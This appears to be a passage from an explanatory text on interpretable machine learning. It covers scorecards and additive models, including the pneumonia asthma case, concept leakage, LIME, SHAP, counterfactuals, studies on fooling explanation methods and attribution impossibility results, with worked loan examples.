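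Angelino and colleagues found that these lists were about as accurate as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and as COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes in more than 130 factors and is used in US courts. They also warn that the lists only make predictions. A list doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong prediction, and it contains no evidence about what would happen if a judge acted on it.

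### Additive models and the asthma rule

Scorecards and rule lists change abruptly at their thresholds, so in the chest-pain score a 66th birthday is suddenly worth half a point. An additive model replaces each item with a curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

`log-odds = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …`

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where contributions can be added, with 0 standing for 50% and −2.2 for about 10%. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model that adds contributions this way, reading each input's contribution from a curve, to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The baseline was about −2.2. Being 86 added about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C added at least 1. If every other curve contributed nothing, an 86-year-old with that fever would have log-odds of about −0.85, or a 30% risk. A patient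 under 50 with the same fever gets about −0.27 for age instead, and the risk is 19%. A reader can study one curve at a time because the fever adds the same amount at every age. The full model also has ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which a reader can view as heat maps.

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on pneumonia data so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-based model in the same project learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the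 treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

The model had learned the combined effect of the disease and the treatment. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the pattern held for them too.

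The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing about asthma. They knew several ways to correct this, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment and therefore looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate model with one weight per input, in which they could change the weight for asthma.

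Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found the asthma effect again in their additive model, where an expert can delete or redraw the curve. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed these effects in the original study, and they may have the same cause as the asthma effect. The heart rate curve looked strange because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently treated all of these as normal and entered them as 0.

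Readability had limits even here. The curve showed that the model treated asthma as protective, but doctors had to explain why. A false pattern that matched their expectations might have gone unnoticed. Deleting the asthma curve may not remove the whole effect, since wheezing is also an input and could account for part of it.

A model's readability depends on its size as well as its form. A determined doctor could look at all 56 terms in the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, uses 3,956 inputs and has more than 4,400 terms. Each prediction is still an exact sum, and sorting the terms shows which ones mattered most for a given patient, but hardly anyone will read the whole model.

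### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

Additive models need inputs that already mean something, such as age or temperature. The pixels of a scan do not. A concept bottleneck model is a network that must first predict a short list of named concepts and then decide from those alone:

`raw input → named concepts → decision`

In the chest-pain clinic, a network could read the raw ECG signal and output "ECG abnormal: 0.9", which would then go into the scorecard. Staff can follow the scorecard step and intervene in it. If a cardiologist judges the ECG to be normal, she sets the value to 0 and the score changes. But the network that reads the signal is still an ordinary one, so staff cannot see why it rated the signal abnormal. Somebody also has to choose the concepts and label them in the training cases.

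The main failure of these models is concept leakage, in which a concept's value also carries information about something else. For example, a lender's network might read bank statements and estimate whether an applicant's income is stable. If applicants from one district tend to get 0.91 and everyone else 0.99, and applicants from that district have defaulted more often, the second stage can learn to refuse anyone below 0.95. The screen would then show "stable income: yes" for every applicant, even though the decision depends on the district.

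This can happen without anyone intending it. If engineers train both stages together, training rewards any change that improves the final decision, including changes that make the concept values less accurate as descriptions. Training the stages separately removes that reward, but the second stage can still use whatever in the statements makes the difference between 0.91 and 0.99.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose the system shows a refused applicant's income as stable, and a loan officer checks it, agrees and sets the value to 1. The system now approves the loan, although the officer has only confirmed its existing assessment of the income.

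Engineers can round each concept estimate to 0 or 1 before the second stage. This prevents most leakage, though with a long list of concepts, the combination of rounded values can still carry hidden information. Rounding may also reduce accuracy if the list omits something important. To detect leakage, engineers can train another second stage on the true concept labels. If it predicts worse than the one trained on the network's estimates, those estimates probably contain extra information. High accuracy in a bottleneck model is therefore hard to interpret, since some of it may come from leakage.

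### Why a network's activations are not reasons

An ordinary deep network has no named concepts in the middle. It has units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result, called its activation. Here is a toy network for the refused loan applicant, with income (3.0) and debt (1.5) in tens of thousands and 2 missed payments:

`A = max(0, 0.8 × missed + 0.4 × debt − 0.5 × income) = 0.7`

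`B = max(0, 0.5 × missed − 0.9 × debt + 0.6 × income) = 1.45`

`output = 1.2 × A − 0.5 × B + 0.1 = 0.215`

A positive output means refusal. This trace is complete, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Unit A might pass for "financial strain", but lenders have no word for unit B, which rises with income and missed payments and falls with debt. Part of the reason the applicant was refused is that B was only 1.45. The effect of each input also depends on the others, because a unit outputs zero when its sum is below zero. The units therefore can't be read one at a time, as an additive model's curves can.

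Real networks also use a single unit for several concepts. Suppose missed payments raise one unit by 1, a recent house move raises another by 1, and self-employment raises both by 0.7. The two units represent three concepts, which works well enough if few applicants fit more than one. But an activation of 0.7 in the first unit could mean self-employment or a mild case of missed payments, and the reader has to check the second unit to tell which. In a large network, the reader would have to compare thousands of units without a list of the concepts they encode. Sparse autoencoders are one method for trying to separate these concepts.

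Models also become harder to read as the number of terms grows. *TabAbax* (2026) describes a network for tabular data whose classifier uses all of its 28.85 million weights in every prediction. Reading one weight per second, day and night, would take eleven months. The network also takes in past cases along with the new one, so its output depends on those cases too, and mislabelled ones can make predictions worse without any warning.

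Researchers can still name what they find inside a network. Pafla and colleagues caution that these names often come from the person doing the explaining, and that readers can mistake them for the model's own concepts. For example, the label "financial strain" for unit A fits this applicant, but the unit would also reach 0.7 for someone with an income of 50,000 and no debts who had forgotten four payments. A reader could not tell from the log that the label no longer fit.

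### Rudin's argument

Rudin concludes that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones after the fact. One reason is that a separate explanation may not be faithful to the original model. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. Even an explanation that agrees with the model's outputs may not show how the model produced them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, but Rudin points out that COMPAS could have produced those scores from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

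Rudin also points to problems in how people use these tools. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, so judges have to account for that separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% for a rule list with three inputs.

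A large loss of accuracy would be a reason not to use readable models, but Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between readability and accuracy. Rudin's explanation for why there often isn't one is that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. The larger this group of models, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a readable one. Rudin presents this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee an accurate readable model for any particular problem.

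Rudin therefore suggests banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The main obstacles Rudin sees are that companies can charge for secret models and that readable models take more work to build.

The second obstacle may be shrinking. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise short rule and scoring programs for clinical prediction. They report accuracy comparable to the best existing methods. A doctor can read the finished program, but the language model also suggests thresholds from its general medical knowledge, so the origin of a particular number may be as hard to trace as it was in MYCIN.

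### What readability costs on tables of data

Recent comparisons support Rudin on some problems but not others. Most test the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model of the kind Caruana and colleagues built.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found no meaningful loss of accuracy from using a readable model. Target leakage means that an input gives away the answer, which is a different problem from concept leakage. In one of the paper's main comparisons, the EBM scored 0.8430, a neural network 0.8432, and CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, 0.8439. The best of the large pretrained networks scored 0.8440. These differences are all well inside the margin of 0.005 that the researchers had set in advance. The EBM took a tenth of a second to process the 88,413 people in the test group,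 while the pretrained network took about 19 minutes.

Additive models do less well on other data. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared a plain additive model, without pairs, with XGBoost, another method that adds up decision trees. XGBoost was better at predicting a number on 12 of 14 tasks and at predicting a category on 5 of 10. Allowing a curve to change with the value of another input closed about a third of the gap.

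The gap arises partly because some inputs matter only in combination. Suppose a disease affects people who have exactly one of two blood markers raised, and each marker is raised in half the population, independently of the other. Half the people are ill whether or not the first marker is raised, and the same is true of the second. Each marker's curve is therefore flat, although the two markers together predict the disease perfectly. A term for the pair would solve this, but Krishnamoorthy (2026) notes in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* that EBMs choose their pairs after fitting the single curves and may give such pairs low priority. Krishnamoorthy's more compact alternative came close to tuned tree methods across 40 datasets with 14 to 28 times fewer components. The EBM was slightly more accurate, but its tables of values were much larger.

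The broadest comparison is TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. A 400-point lead means an expected 10 wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). TabAbax reproduces the ranking from October 2026. The last column of the table below applies the Elo formula to those ratings.

| Method | Elo | How much lower the best method's error is, on average | Expected to beat the EBM on |
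|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 98% of datasets |
| LightGBM (many small trees) | 1,410 | 17.1% | 71% |
| XGBoost (many small trees) | 1,359 | 17.8% | 65% |
| EBM (additive) | 1,254 | 20.6% | – |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 18% |

Elo ignores the size of a win, so CatBoost's lead of 0.0009 in the heart study would count as much as a large one. The error column is a better measure of the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model. The EBM is only a little behind the tree methods, which were the usual choice for tabular data when Rudin was writing, but clearly behind the best pretrained networks. That second gap has grown quickly. The EBM was 277 Elo points behind the leader in the original *TabArena* (2025) ranking and is now about 700 behind.

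Rudin's claim that a trade-off between accuracy and readability is not inevitable still stands, but it is no longer safe to assume that a readable model will match the best available one. An average over 51 datasets also can't show which model will work best in a particular case, so the lender or hospital has to test readable models on its own data, as Rudin's rule would require. It should try more than one, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for predicting categories.

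A benchmark that fixes its data in advance also can't measure how much predictions improve when people read the model and then correct the data, a benefit Rudin considers important. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models and correcting the data improved the predictions far more. The asthma case suggests that this benefit can be large.

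### Text and images

For images and text, there is usually no scorecard to compare with the network. A curve for the brightness of one pixel is uninformative because an object can appear anywhere in the picture, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes a similar distinction between deep networks, which generally perform best where data are plentiful, and additive models, which remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets.

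The practical choice is therefore between an ordinary network and one with a readable part. Rudin's example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and the weighted sum of these similarities determines the answer. Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But another part of the network calculates the similarities, and a reader can't see why it rates two heads as similar. As with a concept bottleneck, most of the computation happens before the part a reader can follow.

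Language models that write free text are even harder to replace with a scorecard. A clinic can replace its chest-pain chatbot with one because the decision has two outcomes and depends on four facts, but a scorecard could not summarise a patient's file.

### Kroll's opposing view

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll rejects the premise that some systems are inherently inscrutable. Kroll calls it a category error because it blames a tool for decisions made by the people who built and deployed it. Outsiders can demand to know why those people thought the tool was good enough, and if they had no reasons, Kroll calls that malpractice. Aircraft software is also too complex for a passenger to follow, yet its makers can give strong guarantees about how it behaves.

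On this view, there are two ways to understand a system without following its arithmetic. One is to study its design, including its purpose, the alternatives its makers rejected and how they tested it. The other is to study its behaviour by comparing inputs, outputs and results across many cases. ProPublica studied the behaviour of COMPAS without access to its formula, and found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll adds that this disparity follows mathematically from the local arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone, but the audit still revealed the unfairness.

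COMPAS fits Kroll's argument well. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says it would be readable if its owner published it. It is opaque because a company keeps it secret. The toy loan network is different, since publishing every weight would not give unit B a meaning. Kroll would reply that people can still scrutinize the choice to use a network for loans, even if they can't scrutinize unit B.

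The two approaches catch different faults. It takes an audit of many cases to find out how often the three-rule CORELS list is wrong about black and white defendants, because reading the list would not reveal it. But the asthma rule would have passed an audit of past predictions, because it was accurate for patients who had received intensive care. In a careful design review, reviewers might have asked whether the predictions would hold for patients sent home, which is the sort of question Kroll wants them to ask. But the project's researchers were careful and had doctors on the team, and they still found the problem only because one of their models was simple enough to read.

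## Explaining a prediction by its inputs

Anyone who can run a lender's model can change an applicant's income, run it again and see how the output changes, even if they can't read the model itself. Several popular methods use such experiments to produce post-hoc explanations of a single decision. Feature attributions give each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

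An invented loan score makes it possible to check these methods by hand:

`score = 60 + income − debt − 5 × missed − 0.5 × debt × missed`

Income and debt are in thousands, and the lender refuses anyone who scores under 60. The applicant from the earlier examples, with an income of 30, debts of 15 and 2 missed payments, scores 60 + 30 − 15 − 10 − 15 = 50. The last term makes debt lower the score more for applicants who have missed payments. The main methods described here need only the inputs and outputs, so they would work the same way if a neural network had produced the score.

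### LIME: a simple model around one case

Over a small enough range, a complicated model often behaves much like a simple one. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses this to explain one case at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Make many copies of the case, each with random changes.
2. Run the model on every copy.
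3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the results. Its weights are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

`L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)`

Here *f* is the model to explain, *x* is the case and *z* is a copy. L measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a ban on using more than ten inputs. D is the distance between the copy and the case, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. Copies of a document have words removed, and copies of an image have patches greyed out.

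If the copies scatter evenly around the loan applicant, LIME gives roughly +1 point for each extra thousand of income, −2 for each extra thousand of debt and −12.5 for each missed payment. The debt figure is −2 because each extra thousand lowers the score by one point directly and by another half point for each of the applicant's two missed payments. For an applicant with no missed payments, the debt figure would be −1.

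LIME's explanation depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose the lender explains the yes-or-no decision instead of the score, using copies that change income and debt by at most 2 and leave the missed payments unchanged. The best copy scores only 56, so the model refuses every copy, and LIME gives all the inputs a weight of zero. Wider changes would produce some approvals and a different explanation.

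The random copies are another source of variation. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the uncertainty is too important to overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME's faithfulness on readable models of product reviews that used at most ten words per prediction, and it recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered. This is encouraging, although readable models are where LIME is least needed. LIME can also miss features that its copies never vary. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that the colour is the reason.

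### Shapley values: averaging over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. When they are used to explain a prediction, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score.

Take a reference applicant with an income of 40, debts of 5 and no missed payments, who scores 95. The difference to explain is −45 points. Starting from the reference, switch one input at a time to the real applicant's value and note how far the score moves. The order matters, because the extra debt costs 10 points if there are no missed payments yet and 20 if there are already two. The Shapley value is the average over every order:

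| Order of switching | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, missed | −10 | −10 | −25 |
| income, missed, debt | −10 | −20 | −15 |
| debt, income, missed | −10 | −10 | −25 |
| debt, missed, income | −10 | −10 | −25 |
| missed, income, debt | −10 | −20 | −15 |
| missed, debt, income | −10 | −20 | −15 |
| **Average** | **−10** | **−15** | **−20** |

The general formula for input *i* groups together the orders that give the same result:

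`φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]`

There are *n* inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea together with LIME and several other methods under the name SHAP. They showed that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the values account exactly for the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

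Exact calculation takes far more computing time as the number of inputs grows. Three inputs give 8 combinations, but 20 give more than a million, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum to altered copies of the input, much as LIME does, but weights the copies so that the fit gives estimates of the Shapley values.

### What the reference means

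The attributions above explain why the applicant scored 50 and not 95, and they would change with a different reference. If the reference applicant earns 30 instead of 40, the gap shrinks to 35 points and the values become 0 for income, −15 for debt and −20 for missed payments. Income gets 0 because the two applicants earn the same, although the model uses income exactly as before. Against someone with the same debts and missed payments who earns only 20, income would get +10. Depending on the reference, the lender could truthfully report that income counted against the applicant, made no difference or helped.

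*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) recommends choosing the reference to suit the question and reading every attribution as a contrast with that reference. This fits the finding reported by Confalonieri and colleagues that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A loan applicant might learn most from a comparison with people the lender only just approved. Many tools instead average over a group of references, such as past applicants. Averaging over the two references above, for example, gives −5 for income, which matches the result of neither comparison.

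Merrick and Taly use an imaginary removal company to show that SHAP, as originally defined, can credit an input the model ignores. The company's model ignores lifting ability and recommends hiring every man and no women. In the company's data, 10% of applicants are women, none of them good lifters, 50% are men who lift well, and 40% are men who don't. For a man who lifts well, SHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting. This happens because this version of SHAP fills in missing inputs using correlations in the data. Since every good lifter is a man, knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation.

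Kernel SHAP breaks that correlation and correctly gives lifting zero. But for a second model, which hires only men who are good lifters, it gives 0.45 to lifting and just 0.05 to being male, because nearly everyone in the reference data is male. A manager could easily conclude that sex hardly mattered, even though the model would reject every woman. All these methods use Shapley values, so the proof that those values are unique does not settle which answer to use.

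### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

The refused applicant may care more about how to get the loan than about the gap to some reference. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes them as machine learning's standard approach to helping people understand decisions and change future ones. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the EU's highest court has also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

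The method is a search for the nearest case that gets a different decision:

`minimise distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)`

For the applicant, any one of these changes is enough:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Debt of 10 instead of 15 | 60 + 30 − 10 − 10 − 10 = 60 |
| Income of 40 instead of 30 | 60 + 40 − 15 − 10 − 15 = 60 |
| One missed payment instead of two | 60 + 30 − 15 − 5 − 7.5 = 62.5 |

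Which change is smallest depends on how the lender measures their size. In raw numbers, the missed payment is the smallest change, because 1 is less than 5 or 10, but a missed payment and a thousand in debt are not comparable units. The lender could instead divide each change by how much that input typically varies. If incomes typically vary by 20 and debts by 5, a rise of 10 in income is a smaller change than a cut of 5 in debt.

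An applicant could also score exactly 60 by both earning 2 more and owing 4 less. With two missed payments, the rise in income plus twice the cut in debt only has to reach 10, so there are infinitely many valid counterfactuals. The lender has to select one or a few to report, and it could choose those that make the model look most reasonable. Freiesleben, Meding and König add in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that most software uses shortcuts in the search and finds a close counterfactual, not necessarily the closest.

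A counterfactual also has to be feasible. The applicant can't undo a payment missed last year, so a search for counterfactuals to use as advice should hold that input fixed unless the record is wrong. Paying off 5,000 may be possible, but a pay rise of a third is probably not. The lender may also replace the model before the applicant has saved the money. A poorly designed search can even produce an impossible person, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years of work experience, and the model's output for such a person may be meaningless.

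Even feasible advice may miss its purpose. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "recourse" for advice that should change both the decision and the actual outcome, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. Moving a debt into a relative's name might change the decision but would not make repayment more likely.

### Why the largest attribution is not the best advice

Missed payments have the largest Shapley value in magnitude, −20, but they are the one input the applicant can't change. Income, by contrast, has an attribution of zero when the reference income is 30, but earning 10 more would secure the loan.

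The attributions don't measure the effect of acting on them either. Debt's attribution is −15, but cutting debt to the reference level of 5 would raise the applicant's score by 20, from 50 to 70. With two missed payments on the record, each thousand of debt lowers the score by two points. The −15 is an average that includes orders in which debt is added before the missed payments. LIME's slopes suit this question better because they describe small changes from the applicant's current position. But they don't show whether the applicant can make those changes, or whether the slope stays the same all the way to the threshold.

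### When the methods disagree

Different attribution methods can give different answers about the same case without making any mistake. Gradient × Input, for example, multiplies each input's value by the slope of the model at that point. For the loan applicant, the methods give:

| Method | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (points per unit) | +1 | −2 | −12.5 |
| Shapley values (reference income 40) | −10 | −15 | −20 |
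| Gradient × Input | +30 | −30 | −25 |

Missed payments rank first in two rows and last in the third. Income counts in the applicant's favour in two rows and against them in the other. Even a formula with five terms can produce these differences.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees didn't expect the methods to give each input the same number, but they did expect the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs. One recalled an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal.

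The researchers then compared six methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network with only seven inputs about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. The methods generally agreed less on the loan data, which had 20 inputs. For news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words at the same rank. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches of an image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the rankings from two methods that rank single pixels were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001.

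A second group of 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and Gradient × Input 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. The second reason is worrying because it favors plausible explanations over faithful ones. If a model relies on an applicant's postcode, an explanation that leaves out the postcode may well look more sensible.

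*AGOP-IxG* (2026) benchmarked attribution methods on artificial data and on real data, including credit records, and found that none was best under all conditions.

### Models built to fool the explanation

The methods described so far give conflicting answers even when everyone is honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a lender, or a company that supplies models to courts, that wants to hide discrimination from a regulator. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial copies of a person's data, many of which don't resemble any real person's. The company can therefore build a model that behaves one way for real people and another way for the copies.

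To test this, the researchers built models that discriminated as much as possible. The models for defendants and for crime in local communities used only race, and the model for loan applicants used only sex. The researchers then disguised the models. In the simplest version of the test, LIME ranked a harmless input first instead of race for every test case in the two crime datasets. In the loan data, it ranked a harmless input first instead of sex for 91% of applicants. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The disguise worked for 84% of defendants, 85% of loan applicants and 100% of communities. A more complicated disguise kept race out of SHAP's top place in only about 70% of cases.

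The models designed to hide discrimination from LIME made exactly the same decisions about real cases as the openly discriminatory ones. Those designed to hide it from SHAP made the same decisions in 75% to 91% of cases. A regulator who compared decisions by race or sex would therefore still find the discrimination. This supports Kroll's preference for auditing a system's behaviour across many people. An explanation of one decision that shows no sign of discrimination is weak evidence that a model is fair, particularly if the company under investigation can design the model to fool the explanation method.

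### An impossibility theorem

Even if a model wasn't built to mislead, its attributions can reveal nothing about how it responds to small changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

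In a simple example, income is the only input, the applicant earns 30 thousand and the reference earns 40 thousand. Models A and B both give a score of 50 at 30 thousand and 60 at 40 thousand. In model A, the score rises steadily by one point per thousand. In model B, it falls between 28 and 32 thousand, then rises. A complete method must attribute the whole difference, −10, to income in both models. A small pay rise would increase the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B, but the attribution can't distinguish the two cases.

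The general proof works in a similar way. Choose any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution. By bending the model far from the applicant, where the reference lies, it is possible to construct a model with both. Now suppose someone uses the attribution to test whether more income raises the score. Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects such an effect when there is one, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports none. In the worst case over all the models in question,

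`sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1`

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough to bend like model B, which include neural networks but not purely linear models. A worst case over all possible networks might not be typical of the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and explained 20 cases per network. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

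People do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the result. The loan applicant's zero for income shows why that inference is unsafe.

Their remedy is to run the model on the changed input. To find out whether an extra thousand in income helps, the lender can enter 31 and look at the score. Checking many inputs at once takes more runs. For ten inputs, under an assumption about how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity to small changes more than 90% of the time. A counterfactual explanation already includes such a check, because the software has to run the model on the proposed change to confirm that the decision flips.

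### Whether the decision was wrong

An applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake wants to contest it rather than follow advice. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that popular explanation methods can't provide sufficient grounds for contesting a decision. Their formal results cover counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. Anchors finds conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same for similar cases. For the loan score, one such condition is "two missed payments and debts of at least 15", which guarantees refusal for anyone with an income below 40.

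Suppose the applicant learns that a debt of 10 would have led to approval. They might object that people who owe 10 and 15 are so alike that they should get the same decision. Even if this is correct, it only shows that one of the two decisions is wrong, and that could be the approval. Similarly, if LIME showed that a higher income lowered the score, the model's estimates might be wrong somewhere near the applicant. But the error might be too small to affect any decision, or might affect only someone else. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models make errors somewhere, so evidence of such an error is a weak reason to overturn a particular refusal.

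They propose three kinds of evidence that would be stronger:

- **Conflicting models.** If 40 out of 100 models that fit the lender's data equally well would approve the applicant, the estimated chance that a model picked at random is wrong about the applicant is at least 40%. This assumes that the inputs are right and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model.
- **Incorrect inputs.** If one of the missed payments was the bank's error, the corrected score is 62.5 and the lender should approve the loan by its own standards. Applicants would need to see their data and try out corrected values.
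- **Overlooked evidence.** The applicant may have missed both payments while in hospital, which the score doesn't take into account.

This seems right about what evidence would justify reversing a decision. Counterfactuals don't provide that evidence, but they can help an applicant look for it in the bank's files. The third counterfactual in the loan example shows that a single wrongly recorded payment would be decisive, so the applicant knows which record to check first.

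### What attributions are good for

Defenders of attribution methods reply that many of these failures come from asking the wrong question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many of them to choices that users never state, such as the reference, and notes that attributions don't answer causal questions unless the method was designed to. On this view, zero is the correct attribution for the loan applicant's income when the reference applicant earns the same.

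The best argument for attributions is that they help people find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy was only 57%. A version trained without many of these misleading words scored 89% on the original test but 69% on the web pages, so a developer who looked only at the test scores would have chosen the worse model.

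In another experiment, LIME's developers deliberately trained a model to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group, and answering the same questions twice may have made some students more suspicious. Still, the explanations highlighted patches of snow, which point to the model's flaw much more specifically than a wrong answer does.

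A developer can test such a clue by editing out the snow and running the model again. The test is necessary because *Feature salience* (2026) found that attributions for images depended largely on how visually prominent a feature was, even when its prominence had nothing to do with what the model had learned. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. This defence of explanations is convincing for developers, who can run the model as often as they like, but it helps the refused applicant much less, since applicants usually get one explanation and can't test it.

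As a partial solution, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching to each explanation a plain statement of what the reader can and can't conclude from it. The paper works out the mathematical guarantees behind two such cards, one for counterfactuals in lending and one for SHAP in medical diagnosis. A card for the loan applicant's Shapley values might explain that they compare the applicant with someone who earns 40,000, owes 5,000 and has never missed a payment. It would also have to warn that −15 for debt is not the number of points the applicant would gain by paying it down.

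## Tracing the computation inside a network

Running a model again with altered inputs shows which inputs matter, but it doesn't reveal any intermediate conclusions. MYCIN's history tree listed such conclusions, for example that an organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. A neural network may compute something equivalent, but its activations aren't labeled. Researchers therefore have to find the intermediate conclusions and test whether the output depends on them.

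### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a network's activations to predict whether a concept is present. Researchers run the network on many cases where they know whether the concept is present, record the activations, and fit the classifier to some of them. If it is accurate on the remaining cases, the activations contain information about the concept.

In the lender's two units, missed payments raise one by 1, a house move raises the other by 1, and self-employment raises both by 0.7. A probe could add the two activations and report self-employment whenever the total is over 1.2. An applicant who is only self-employed scores 1.4, while someone with only missed payments or only a house move scores 1. The probe wrongly flags people who have missed payments and moved house but aren't self-employed, since they score 2, but it will still be accurate overall if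 there are few of them.

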